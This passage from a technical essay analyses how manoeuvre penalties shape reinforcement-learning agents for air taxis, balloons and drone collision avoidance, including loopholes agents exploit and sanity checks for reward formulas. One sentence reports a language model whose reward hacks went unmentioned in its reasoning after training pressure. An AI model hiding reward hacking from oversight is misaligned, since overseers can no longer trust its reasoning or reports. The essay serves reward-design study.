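where b is the fraction of charge left and σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. With the battery at 20%, the term is close to zero, so the balloon can pump freely. At 10% it is 1,250, the same as the cost of being about 35 kilometres from the target. At 5% it is almost 2,500, or about 50 kilometres. The cost of pumping therefore depends on whether the balloon can afford it, and no one has to decide in advance how many descents are too many.

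Other balloons need different penalties. Saunders and colleagues study cheap latex balloons that drop sand to climb and release helium to descend. They use the distance reward alone, although a penalty on movement in both directions would make sense because both supplies are limited and can't be replaced in flight. They encourage economy in other ways, by including the remaining sand and helium in the agent's state and letting it choose how quickly to reach a new height, with slower changes using less. The agent also has an indirect reason to save both, because a balloon that has run out can no longer steer. Schuler, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave power out of the reward for their solar balloons because it isn't scarce. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation*,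 by contrast, favours short journeys and low actuation costs, meaning the costs of operating the controls.

### What could justify a rising count

The strongest energy-based argument for Murthy and colleagues' rising penalty is that another climb is riskier for an aircraft close to its battery reserve than for one that has just taken off. But the number of past climbs is a poor guide to the charge remaining. An aircraft may have plenty of charge left after five climbs on a short trip, but little after one climb on a long trip. A penalty based on remaining charge, like the one for the balloon, would reflect this difference, provided the agent's state included the battery level.

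The rising count is easier to defend as a way to prevent constant changes of height. That was one of the researchers' aims, and more than ten climbs per aircraft is a good reason for it. The penalty is small for an aircraft's first few climbs and becomes a strong deterrent only if the aircraft makes many more. Counting only climbs also roughly tracks descents, because an aircraft that starts at the lowest of five levels can't have descended more often than it has climbed, and the two totals can't differ by more than four.

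If the purpose is to reduce workload, the formula should probably count descents as well as climbs, because an instruction to descend takes as much radio time as an instruction to climb. Workload also depends on how many instructions people are handling at once across all the traffic, and a count for one aircraft over its whole flight doesn't measure that. In the Austin system, each aircraft chooses its own height, so there may be no controller issuing instructions.

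Passenger comfort fits the rising count somewhat better, since people may accept one or two changes of height but become annoyed by the eighth. But they would also notice descents, and two changes in a minute would probably bother them more than two changes half an hour apart. A count of recent climbs and descents that falls during steady flight would be closer to what they experience. Designers would still need evidence from passengers about how quickly the annoyance grows, which an energy model can't provide.

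## Calculating when the agent will refuse to climb

Once designers have chosen what to penalize, they can calculate which climbs the penalty will rule out before they train the agent. A climb improves the agent's score if the crowding or noise it avoids would have lowered the score by more than the penalty does. The two amounts are equal at the break-even point. If the penalty is any larger, an agent that has learned its reward function well will stay at its current altitude.

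### The break-even rule

In the reward function that Murthy and colleagues use for their air taxis, a neighbour on the same level costs an aircraft 0.1 × w per step, where w is the proximity weight: 1 for a close neighbour (within 150 metres) and less for one further away. If a climb ends T steps of this crowding, it saves 0.1 × w × T. The k-th climb costs 0.05 × k. After multiplying each side by its weight in the reward function, the climb pays when

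0.1 × w × T × ρₛ > 0.05 × k × ρₑ

where ρₛ is the weight on separation and ρₑ the weight on energy. This simplifies to

k < 2wT × ρₛ/ρₑ.

For example, suppose the two weights are equal and a neighbour one kilometre away (w ≈ 0.64) would stay at that distance for five steps. The right-hand side is then 6.4, so the agent gains by climbing if this is its sixth climb or earlier, and loses from the seventh onward.

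For simplicity, the rule ignores the discount factor and applies the penalty once per climb. It also assumes that relief begins as soon as the aircraft starts to climb and that the next level is empty. If that level is occupied, w should be the difference in crowding between the two levels. If there are several neighbours, their proximity weights add up.

### Three weightings

Weights of 0.95 on separation and 0.05 on energy give a ratio of 19. At that ratio, the benefit of escaping one close neighbour for a single step outweighs the penalty on each of an aircraft's first 37 climbs and equals the penalty on the 38th. An aircraft in this system is very unlikely to climb that often, so the penalty should hardly ever stop a useful climb.

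With equal weights, one step of relief justifies only the first climb. The second breaks even, and the fifth needs three steps.

With a weight of 0.05 on separation and 0.95 on energy, the first climb is worthwhile only if it relieves the agent of a close neighbour for at least ten steps, and the fifth only if it does so for at least 48. This agent should therefore tolerate a good deal of crowding before it first climbs, and more before each later climb.

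The reported behaviour loosely fits these predictions. Without an energy term, one agent averaged more than ten climbs per aircraft. At the lightest energy weight, the tenth climb would still be worth making for one step of relief from a neighbour 1.8 kilometres away, so the penalty should mostly remove climbs that achieved almost nothing. That would explain how some agents rarely climbed yet had few losses of separation. More aircraft also stayed at 1,000 feet as the energy weight rose, as the rule predicts. A proper test would need data on individual decisions.

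### Long crowding outweighs brief danger

The rule depends on how long a neighbour stays close, which has little to do with how dangerous that neighbour is. A rough calculation shows how much this matters, using the cruising speed and climb rate from the energy model and four-second steps, a length used in other air-taxi research.

Two aircraft flying straight at each other are within 2.5 kilometres for about a minute. Climbing one level takes half a minute, and for nearly all of that time the neighbours on the old level still count in the separation term. If the agent starts climbing as soon as the other aircraft comes into range, it reaches the new level at about the moment they would have met. The climb may have prevented a collision, but it improves the separation term only for the second half of the encounter, when the other aircraft is flying away. This improvement equals about four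 steps of relief from a close neighbour. At weights of 0.05 and 0.95, even a first climb needs ten such steps to be worthwhile, so the agent should hold its level.

Now suppose the neighbour is flying the same way at the same speed, one kilometre ahead, and will stay there for five minutes. Climbing avoids the equivalent of about 43 steps next to a close neighbour. At the same weights, that justifies even a fourth climb, although the two aircraft were never getting closer.

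The reward function has no separate penalty for loss of separation to correct this. The agent doesn't observe a neighbour's direction of flight, so it would probably learn a compromise between the two situations. In a network where most crowding comes from aircraft following one another, that compromise could work poorly in head-on encounters.

The rule leaves out two further effects. Each climb raises the penalty for every later climb by 0.05, so an aircraft that expects to climb four more times should weigh its first climb as if it carried the fifth climb's penalty. A climb also relieves the neighbour, but the climbing aircraft's score includes only its own relief. If the score counted the relief of both, twice as many climbs would be worthwhile. Both effects make the agent less likely to climb than the traffic as a whole would justify.

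### Climbing to reduce noise

The same method works for noise. With weights of 0.1 on noise and 0.9 on energy, climbing from 1,000 to 3,000 feet adds a penalty of 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. The penalty per step is 0.1 lower at 3,000 feet than at 1,000 feet, so five steps at the higher altitude are enough to offset the climb.

The levels differ widely around this average. The first climb incurs a penalty of 0.045 and saves about 0.035 per step, so the agent recovers the penalty within two steps. The last climb, from 2,500 to 3,000 feet, incurs a penalty of 0.18 and saves only about 0.018 per step, so recovering it takes about ten steps. An aircraft near the end of its trip might therefore do best to stop climbing partway.

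On most flights, though, the rule predicts that this agent will climb to 3,000 feet. For an aircraft with 100 steps left to fly, the energy weight would have to exceed 0.995 before staying at 1,000 feet scored better than climbing. But Murthy and colleagues report that when they prioritised energy, the aircraft stayed at 1,000 feet for the whole episode. If this includes the agent with an energy weight of 0.9, the rule is wrong about that agent by a wide margin.

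That agent's training score settled at around −15, which doesn't explain the difference. If this is the undiscounted total for one aircraft, it could come from spending 150 steps at 1,000 feet or from climbing under a heavier penalty than the rule assumes. Training may also have settled on a poor policy, since this was the agent whose score stayed low for about 2,000 iterations before jumping.

The method works better on the earlier two-goal system of Murthy and colleagues, in which aircraft always flew at the top level once the noise weight reached 0.7. At that weight, descending from 3,000 to 2,500 feet adds about 0.125 to the noise penalty at each step, while each neighbour left behind reduces the penalty by 0.03. Descending would reduce the total penalty only if it left behind at least five neighbours, which is probably uncommon.

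In the newer system, aircraft stayed at the top through persistent conflicts once the noise weight reached 0.2. The simple calculation wrongly predicts that an aircraft should descend to escape a single neighbour within about 1.4 kilometres, because the penalty for crowding is larger than the penalty for the extra noise. But a neighbour approaching head-on stays within that distance for only about 35 seconds, and the descent takes 30. That delay makes the refusal to descend much less surprising, so designers should include the time a manoeuvre takes in any calculation they rely on.

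### When the formula applies the penalty

The results also depend on whether the first climb is penalized. If it isn't, the penalty for each later climb is 0.05 smaller.

The other is how often the penalty applies. The formula subtracts it at every step where the action is "climb". An aircraft must finish one altitude change before it starts another, but the policy still produces an action at every step during the change. If the program records those steps as climbing, it subtracts the penalty several times for the same climb. At 1,000 feet per minute and four seconds per step, climbing one level takes about eight steps.

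The table shows how many steps of relief from one close neighbour would justify a climb under each reading, ignoring discounting and any delay in relief.

| Separation and energy weights | Climb | One charge per climb | First climb free | Charge at all eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | Fifth | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | First | 1 | 1 | 5 |
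| 0.50 and 0.50 | Fifth | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | First | 10 | 1 | 77 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | Fifth | 48 | 39 | 381 |

Leaving the first climb unpenalized matters most when the energy weight is high, because the agent can then leave the bottom level once for almost any benefit. In the noise example, it would cut the total penalty for reaching 3,000 feet from 0.45 to 0.27, which the aircraft would recover in three steps instead of five. Applying the penalty at every step has a much larger effect. It raises the total to 3.6, which takes 36 steps to recover. With one-second steps, recovery would take 135 steps, which would make staying at 1,000 feet sensible on many trips.

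The text of the study does not specify either detail, though the researchers' public code may. The agent trained on energy alone never climbed, even though it would have lost nothing by climbing once if the first climb carried no penalty. This slightly favours the reading in which the first climb carries a penalty of 0.05.

### Free descents and low starting levels

The comparison above covers only climbing and holding, but an agent picks the best of all its options. The Austin system does not penalize descents, so the agent may descend even when climbing scores higher than holding.

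Suppose an aircraft at 2,000 feet has climbed twice and now has one close neighbour. The level above is empty, and the level below has one aircraft two kilometres away. With equal weights, a third climb scores better than holding if the crowding would otherwise last two steps. But descending removes nearly 80% of the crowding without a penalty, so climbing scores better than descending only if the crowding would last eight steps or more.

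Choosing the descent is reasonable in that case, but each unpenalized descent leaves the aircraft with fewer levels below it. At 1,000 feet it has none, and its only way out is a climb that now carries a larger penalty than earlier climbs did. Over a long flight, an agent that always takes the escape with the smaller penalty will tend to drift downwards and then get stuck.

Aircraft that start at the lowest level are in this position from take-off. An aircraft that joined the network at 3,000 feet could descend four times without penalty before it had to take a penalized climb, whereas every aircraft in the Austin simulation incurs a penalty for its first escape, unless the first climb is exempt.

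### When a speed change is cheaper

An agent that can change speed has another alternative to climbing. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden set separate penalties for the two manoeuvres in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2024). Their simulated air taxis fly over New York City in altitude lanes 300 feet apart. Every four seconds, the agent chooses to slow down, keep its speed, speed up, descend, keep its altitude or climb. The penalty is 0.01 for a climb or descent and 0.001 for a speed change, with a further 0.001 at every step to discourage waiting in the air.

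The agent receives a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). It also receives a smaller penalty, below 0.1 per step, for having another aircraft within about a kilometre, but moving up one lane barely affects this penalty because it changes the distance between two aircraft by less than 100 metres. Nearly all the benefit of a climb therefore comes from making an NMAC less likely. If the NMAC would last one step, a single instruction to climb increases the agent's expected reward when it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. For a speed change, the threshold is a tenth of a percentage point.

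If climbing and changing speed would work equally well, the agent should change speed. It should climb only if climbing lowers the probability by at least 0.9 percentage points more than changing speed does. The required difference may be larger in practice, because climbing to the next lane at 1,000 feet per minute takes 18 seconds, or about five decisions. If the agent has to choose "climb" each time, the penalties for the full climb add up to 0.05.

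Brittain and colleagues report how often their trained agent chose each action during testing:

| Action | Share of decisions | Penalty for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.5% | 0.001 |
| Keep speed | 42.2% | 0 |
| Speed up | 5.0% | 0.001 |
| Descend | 2.8% | 0.01 |
| Keep altitude | 48.8% | 0 |
| Climb | 0.7% | 0.01 |

About 91% of the decisions changed nothing, which is what the penalties were meant to encourage. Speed changes made up 5.5% and altitude changes 3.5%, a modest difference given that the penalty for changing altitude was ten times larger. The researchers attribute the frequent speed increases to the penalty on every step, so some of them probably had nothing to do with avoiding traffic.

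According to the table, the agent descended four times as often as it climbed, but the text describes it as preferring to climb, because the simulated flights started at slightly low altitudes and climbing gave them more separation. The 2023 preprint includes the same statement and adds that the reward function favoured neither direction. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped either the two figures or the words for climbing and descending, but the paper doesn't show which.

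In either case, the agent chose one direction about four times as often as the other, even though the reward function penalized both equally. A designer who sees an agent climb rarely therefore can't conclude that the climb penalty is responsible, because the starting heights may matter just as much. These percentages also cover every decision, including the many made with no traffic nearby, so they don't show what the agent did in a conflict. And without a second agent trained with equal penalties for speed and altitude changes, we can't tell how much the difference in penalties affected the choice.

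### Benefits that arrive late

Discounting makes the break-even rule stricter, because the agent receives the penalty for a climb immediately and the benefit over the steps that follow. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Murthy and colleagues use, a benefit of 1 per step that lasts forever has a discounted total of only 100.

For short periods this makes little difference. At weights of 0.05 on separation and 0.95 on energy, the first climb still needs ten steps of relief. But the fifth now needs 65 steps instead of 48, and the tenth needs 299. The eleventh is never worthwhile, however long one close neighbour would otherwise stay, whereas the simple rule allows any climb if the crowding lasts long enough.

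Discounting also gives the agent a reason to delay a climb, because a later penalty counts for less. While crowding is mild, waiting can improve the score even if the agent will eventually have to climb. Waiting may be harmless when the neighbouring aircraft is far away, but an agent that waits too long may not have enough time left to climb.

### Frequent penalties and rare conflicts

These calculations describe the best policy under the reward function. The agent may never learn that policy in training, especially if it receives the penalty for every manoeuvre but only occasionally meets a conflict in which the manoeuvre helps.

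This may have happened in *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Badea, Groot and colleagues. Their agent changed the heading and speed of simulated aircraft, and in some experiments could also move them to a second altitude level. The researchers wanted it to use that level only as a last resort. They penalized the agent 10 for each intrusion, in which two aircraft on the same level came within 5 nautical miles of each other, and 9 for an aircraft on the second level.

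The penalty for being too close is slightly larger than the penalty for using the second level, but the totals also depend on how long each one lasts. Suppose both apply at every five-second step, as the description of the reward suggests. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 450 knots each would be too close for 40 seconds, or eight steps, for a total penalty of 80. Moving one of them to the second level for exactly those eight steps brings a penalty of 72. If it stays there for one more step, the penalty rises to 81, which is more than the penalty for not moving it at all.

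The researchers add up the scores of all the aircraft, so the reward may count each intrusion twice, once for each aircraft involved. The calculation would then be less severe, because the total penalty for an intrusion would be 160 and the aircraft could spend up to 17 steps on the second level. Turning would still carry a far smaller penalty. By the published formula, even flying directly away from the destination adds only about 0.6 more penalty per step than flying straight towards it.

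The agent never learned to use the second level to prevent intrusions. With ten aircraft, it averaged 0.88 intrusions per episode, more than the 0.52 averaged by an agent that could change only heading and speed. When the researchers trained it with 20 aircraft to create harder conflicts, it still relied mainly on heading and speed, and averaged 1.48 intrusions.

Badea and colleagues suggest that the agent didn't learn the value of changing altitude because too few conflicts required it. They also point out that altitude was a choice between two levels, while heading and speed could vary continuously, which may have made learning harder. The size of the penalty probably also contributed. An untrained policy that picked levels at random would put about five of the ten aircraft on the second level, for a penalty of 45 per step. The agent would quickly learn to avoid that level, and would then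 have few chances to learn that using it can help in a conflict.

*Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) describes an agent trained to keep simulated delivery drones apart, with no penalty for changing altitude. Its only reward was −1 for each loss of separation. When it could change altitude as well as heading and speed, it used climbs and descents almost equally and spread the drones into what were in effect three layers. It also made smaller turns than the version without altitude control and resolved 99.83% of conflicts, compared with 99.7% for that version.

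The contrast fits the idea that a heavy penalty can stop an agent from learning to use altitude, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it. Ribeiro and colleagues had 576 drones in the air at once, and a 20-minute training episode would have contained about 1,000 conflicts without intervention. Their agent had no reason to avoid changing altitude, and it also had far more opportunities to learn when this helped.

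## How agents get round a penalty on manoeuvres

A designer who uses the break-even rule compares a climb only with the alternatives they have thought of, but during training the agent can find other sequences of actions that achieve much the same result without triggering the penalty. It doesn't have to understand the reward function to do this. If it tries such a sequence by chance and loses less reward than it would by climbing, training makes that sequence more likely.

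### Reversing after a pause

The clearest example is a collision avoidance system for drones. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that chooses a vertical instruction (climb, descend or none) and a horizontal instruction (turn left, turn right or none) at each step, which makes nine combinations. Any step with an instruction counts as an alert.

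This agent receives a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Before the researchers tuned the other penalties, it received 0.01 for each step of an alert and 0.05 for a reversal, such as "descend" straight after "climb". With only these penalties, the agent can avoid the one for reversals by stopping the alert for one step and then ordering the opposite manoeuvre, although the aircraft still receives contradictory instructions. Cone and colleagues therefore include a fourth penalty, also 0.05 before tuning, for ending an alert.

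| Three steps | Total without a cost for ceasing | Total with it |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, descend, descend | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Climb, no instruction, descend | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Without the penalty for ceasing, a one-step pause cuts the total by three-quarters. With it, the pause cuts the total by only 0.01, because the agent gives no instruction on that step. Even this reduction disappears if the aircraft has to descend for one step longer to make up for lost time, or if the delay raises the probability of an NMAC by one percentage point. The extra penalty therefore only just works at these values. To remove the advantage completely, the penalty for ceasing would have to be at least 0.06, the sum of the penalties for a reversal and one step of alert.

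Tuning can undo this. Cone and colleagues' final values are about 0.087 for a reversal and 0.013 for ceasing, so stopping an alert before reversing it now reduces the penalty by more than 0.07. The tuned agent's reversal rate was 75% lower than the untuned agent's, but the researchers don't report how often it stopped an alert and then gave the opposite instruction. If they counted only reversals on consecutive steps, some of the improvement may be reversals that went uncounted because the agent paused first. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a parallel from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which training pressure on a language model's written reasoning cut hacking-related wording by 61% but raised the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned from 11.2% to 36.4%.

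The agent may also be able to avoid both penalties by using its horizontal instructions. If the penalty for ceasing applies only when all instructions stop, the agent can climb, turn left and then descend for a total penalty of 0.03. The published description of the reward doesn't make clear whether the penalty works this way.

A more reliable fix would be to record the last vertical instruction and penalize the opposite one at any later point in the same encounter. The agent's state would need to include that record, for the same reason that the Austin agent's state needs to include its climb count.

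Alerts normally have to end, so the penalty for ending one raises the total penalty for a one-step alert from 0.01 to 0.06, which discourages brief warnings. It can also encourage long ones, because with fewer than five steps of the encounter left, the agent is penalised less for continuing an alert than for ending it, provided the simulation doesn't apply the ending penalty when the encounter finishes. Designers can check for this by measuring how long alerts continue after the aircraft have passed each other.

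### Making the agent finish each climb

In the Austin system, an aircraft must reach its new level before the agent can order another change, so the agent cannot reverse a change partway through. Murthy and colleagues say in their two-goal study that this commitment rule stops the agent from switching back and forth between levels and lets it see the full consequences of each decision. Aircraft climb slowly, so an agent that kept interrupting its climbs would rarely learn what a completed one achieves.

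The commitment rule also protects the climb penalty in the later, three-goal system, where Murthy and colleagues increase the climb count when an aircraft rises 500 feet to a higher level. Without the rule, an agent could stop after 400 feet, and the program might never count the climb. The agent could then gain height in short stages without raising the penalty for later climbs.

The drawback is that the agent can't respond to new traffic for about half a minute. Suppose an aircraft starts to climb, and another aircraft then comes into range on the level above, flying straight towards it. At the speeds in the energy model, they would meet at about the time the first aircraft reaches that level. The agent can't stop the climb or turn it into a descent. The other aircraft can change level, but that also takes about half a minute.

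A penalty for reversing gives the agent more room to respond to such emergencies than the commitment rule, which prevents it from reversing even if a collision is certain. With a penalty of 0.05, a reversal is worthwhile whenever it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than five percentage points.

Murthy and colleagues intended their two-goal system to reduce crowding over longer periods, leaving fewer immediate conflicts for separate systems to resolve. The commitment rule is much easier to justify if one of those systems can interrupt a climb. If none can, designers should test encounters in which a neighbouring aircraft appears just after a climb begins.

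The rule doesn't stop an aircraft from completing a climb, completing a descent and then starting again. The Austin agent that averaged more than ten climbs per aircraft was already subject to this rule. The researchers had a use for both the rule and the penalty because preventing half-finished manoeuvres doesn't limit the total number of manoeuvres.

### Waiting in the air

An agent that can change speed can also avoid a penalty on climbing by slowing down and letting the traffic pass. The simulated air taxis in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* can fly at 5 to 65 knots. The penalty for slowing down is a tenth of the penalty for climbing, and there is no penalty for keeping the new speed. With no other penalty, an aircraft could slow to 5 knots and stay there, which might prevent conflicts but would also delay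 its passengers and block the corridor.

The researchers discourage slowing down with a penalty of 0.001 at every four-second step. Slower aircraft take more steps per trip, so they lose more reward. A delay of 40 seconds adds a penalty of 0.01, the same as for one instruction to climb. The agent can still slow an aircraft briefly to let another cross, which is often sensible.

Discounting makes the penalty less effective against very long delays. At 65 knots, a five-nautical-mile trip takes just under five minutes, or about 69 steps. At 5 knots it takes an hour, or 900 steps. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the total penalties for these trips are about 0.05 and 0.10, compared with about 0.07 and 0.90 without discounting. Even an aircraft that never landed would lose only 0.10, so a designer who simply multiplied the penalty by the number of steps would greatly overestimate its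 effect.

Raising the penalty for staying in the air can also give the agent a reason to crash if the simulator removes aircraft after a collision, because the penalty then stops. At 0.01 per step, the discounted penalty for a very long flight would be almost 1, about the same as the penalty for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). At 0.001 per step, it stays far below that, so the agent has little reason to crash.

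Designers can detect waiting by comparing the agent's flight times and speeds with those of an agent that has no climb penalty. They should also look for the opposite problem, hurrying, because a penalty on every step rewards speed. The researchers see this penalty's effect in how often their agent chose to speed up. Speeding up may sometimes leave less time to resolve conflicts.

### Climbing to earn a reward for descending

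An agent can also exploit a bonus for descending. Descending uses less energy than cruising the same distance, so a designer might give the agent a small bonus for each descent. If climbing carries no penalty, the agent can keep descending and climbing back, which raises its score each time but drains the battery.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give a simpler example, in which each move subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching the goal adds 100. If each move in the right direction also adds 3, the agent gets more reward by continuing to circle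 than by reaching the goal.

A climb penalty prevents such cycles if it is at least as large as the bonus for descending. A penalty that rises with each climb may start too low to prevent them. Suppose the Austin agent received 0.12 for each descent and lost 0.05 for its first climb, 0.10 for its second and 0.15 for its third. Ignoring discounting and traffic, it would gain 0.07 on its first round trip and 0.02 on its second but lose 0.03 on its third, so it would make two pointless trips before stopping.

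The designer can find this kind of loophole before training by adding up the rewards for leaving a level and returning to it. If the total is positive, the agent has a reason to repeat the trip. One solution is to subtract on the climb exactly the reward that was added on the descent. This is a simple case of potential-based shaping, in which the added reward is the change in some function of the state. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that some well-known faults in reward design come from added rewards that don't have this form.

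### Splitting and merging manoeuvres

An agent can reduce a penalty on the number of manoeuvres by making fewer, larger ones. If the penalty applies only to large manoeuvres, the agent can split each one into several small ones. In both cases, the total penalty falls, though the aircraft's path may hardly change. Designers can usually detect this by comparing the number of instructions with the total height gained and lost.

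The New York air-taxi simulation limits merging by stopping every climb at the next altitude lane, 300 feet up. To continue, the agent has to choose "climb" again and take another penalty. The number of penalties is therefore roughly proportional to the height gained, and the agent can choose a different action at each lane. This works only because the simulation fixes the size of each step.

Cone and colleagues' collision avoidance agent can merge manoeuvres in another way, by ordering two at once. The penalty for an alert is the same whether the agent orders a climb, a turn or both, so a second manoeuvre adds no penalty. In some situations, their tuned agent orders both immediately. When another aircraft is 10,000 feet directly ahead, for example, the agent orders a right turn and a descent. The researchers would prefer it to try one manoeuvre first and add another only if the conflict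 continues.

Cone and colleagues suggest penalizing combined manoeuvres in future work. This would give the agent a reason to start with a single manoeuvre, but it might also make the system less safe. The tuned agent had fewer near mid-air collisions than the untuned one, and they think this was probably because it issued alerts over a larger area and combined manoeuvres more often. A designer would need to check whether the new penalty removed only the unnecessary combinations.

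A penalty can also change the timing of instructions. Carvell and colleagues penalize their air traffic control agent by

1 − n/10

at each step, where n is the number of steps since its last instruction. After ten steps, or one minute, the penalty stops. If n is 0 on the step when the agent gives an instruction, a single instruction costs 5.5 in total, before weighting. Three instructions a minute apart cost 16.5. Three on consecutive steps cost only 7.5, because each new one replaces most of the penalty still to come from the last.

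The agent therefore learns to give instructions in bursts. Carvell and colleagues recognised the incentive to do this and made use of it. In another system, bursts might be an unwelcome side effect because they are hard for a pilot to follow.

### Turning a burst into one instruction

Their method, online action stacking, merges the instructions after training. The program holds the aircraft's position and speed fixed while it queries the policy for an instruction, updates the ordered heading or level, and queries again. It repeats this until the policy selects no action or instructs another aircraft, then sends the accumulated change as one instruction.

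When the agent guided two aircraft along their routes, stacking reduced the average number of instructions per episode from 14.5 to 7.2. In one case, it combined seven right turns of 10 degrees into a single turn of 70 degrees. In a vertical test, it combined 15 instructions to climb 1,000 feet each into one instruction to climb 15,000 feet.

Designers could instead let the agent choose large manoeuvres directly, but then it has more options to learn. Carvell and colleagues trained a comparison agent with 37 possible actions instead of five. When following routes, it averaged 6.3 instructions, which was not significantly different from the stacked agent's 7.2. In a harder test that also required keeping the two aircraft apart, the stacked agent had one loss of separation in 100 episodes and the comparison agent had nine.

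Stacking was much less successful at limiting instructions in that harder test, because merging a burst of instructions can't help much when the agent keeps starting new bursts. The stacked agent averaged 81 instructions per half-hour episode, or nearly three a minute for just two aircraft. That was fewer than the comparison agent's 126, but still far from the aim of issuing as few as necessary.

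Stacking also prevents the agent from seeing how the aircraft responds to one small instruction before giving the next. With six-second steps, 15 separate climb instructions would take about a minute and a half, and the agent could stop after any of them. With stacking, it commits to the whole climb at once. It can still change the instruction while the aircraft is climbing, which the Austin commitment rule does not allow, but doing so takes up more of the pilot's attention and radio time.

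The training penalty also still applies to the small instructions. Fifteen in a row incur a total penalty of 19.5, compared with 5.5 for one, although with stacking the pilot receives one message in either case. The agent therefore has more reason to avoid a large climb than the pilot's workload would justify. Carvell and colleagues tested vertical stacking with only one aircraft, so their results can't show whether this would deter the agent from a large climb it needed to avoid traffic.

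## Finding the side effect in the formula and in simulation

Some side effects are visible in the reward formula, while others appear only when a trained agent encounters unusual traffic. Designers can save a lot of work by starting with the checks that need only the formula and a calculator, because an error in the formula makes every later result misleading.

### Reading the formula at its extremes

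A designer can start by calculating each term at both ends of its range. This would catch the missing minus sign in the noise term that Murthy and colleagues published. The term is 1 at 1,000 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet, so the printed formula gives an aircraft more reward for making more noise.

The training program must have used the opposite sign, because the agent with weights of 0.1 on noise and 0.9 on energy settled at a score of about −15. Under the printed formula, it could have scored above zero by never climbing.

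Designers could easily mistake an error like this for a side effect of the climb penalty. With the printed sign, the noise and energy terms would both favour staying at 1,000 feet. Someone who copied the formula into a new program would get an agent that didn't climb, and might then cut the climb penalty, which wouldn't help.

The reward in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* raises a similar question about units. When the nearest aircraft is within 3,280 feet but outside the limits for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the agent receives

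−0.1 + 0.0001 × d

where d is the distance to that aircraft. The formula doesn't give a unit for d, and the choice makes a large difference.

| Distance to nearest aircraft | Reward if d is in metres | Reward if d is in feet |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | −0.085 | −0.050 |
| 1,000 ft | −0.070 | 0 |
| 2,000 ft | −0.039 | +0.100 |
| 3,280 ft | 0 | +0.228 |

The researchers describe the term as a penalty, and 3,280 feet is almost exactly 1,000 metres, so they very probably used metres. If they had used feet, the agent would receive a reward of up to 0.228 at every step for flying about a kilometre from another aircraft. Five such steps would more than offset the penalty for an NMAC, and the agent would learn to seek out traffic.

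These checks take minutes, but they test only the formula on paper, and the program may differ from it. To compare the two, a designer can script a short flight with one climb and one neighbouring aircraft, then print every term of the formula at every step. In the Austin system, the printout would also show whether the first climb is penalised and whether the penalty repeats while the aircraft is climbing.

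### Ranking flights by hand

The formula can have the right signs and units and still favour the wrong flights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. Most of the reward functions failed the first three checks. In at least 13 of the papers, the reward depended on behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, rather than only on the results of the drive.

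One of those papers penalized changing lanes. Knox and colleagues point out that this discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver. A climb penalty similarly discourages an aircraft from leaving a crowded level. They recommend measuring outcomes and letting the agent work out how to achieve them. By that standard, a penalty on energy use is easier to defend than a penalty on climbs.

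Another of their checks is to compare pairs of possible journeys. If people agree that one is better, the reward function should give it the higher total. Suppose an air taxi in the Austin system meets another head-on at the same level. In flight A, it climbs one level and passes safely. In flight B, it does the same but later descends and climbs again for no reason. In flight C, it holds its level and the two aircraft lose separation. Nearly everyone would rank A first and C last.

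The table shows the reward for each of the three flights, leaving out penalties that all three share. It uses the earlier estimate that climbing in a head-on encounter avoids the equivalent of four steps beside a close neighbour.

| Flight | Equal weights on separation and energy | Weights of 0.05 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| A: one climb | −0.025 | −0.048 |
| B: an extra, needless climb | −0.075 | −0.143 |
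| C: no climb, loss of separation | −0.200 | −0.020 |

With equal weights, the formula agrees with the human ranking. With nearly all the weight on energy, it puts the loss of separation first.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a single score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

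P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only in the person's judgement. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement. The three flights make three pairs. With equal weights, the reward function ranks all three pairs as the person does, so the coefficient is 1. With the energy-heavy weights, it matches the person only on A and B, and the coefficient falls to −1/3.

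The designer can calculate the coefficient without training an agent or knowing the "true" reward. In a study of 11 practitioners, they were 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that led to good policies when they had access to the coefficient. The test problem was simple, so the result may not carry over to aviation. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the approach to tuning reward functions and learning them from data.

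A formula can score high and still have a serious fault. If a designer compares 100 pairs and the formula reverses only the head-on conflict, the coefficient is 0.98, so the list of reversed pairs is more useful than the score.

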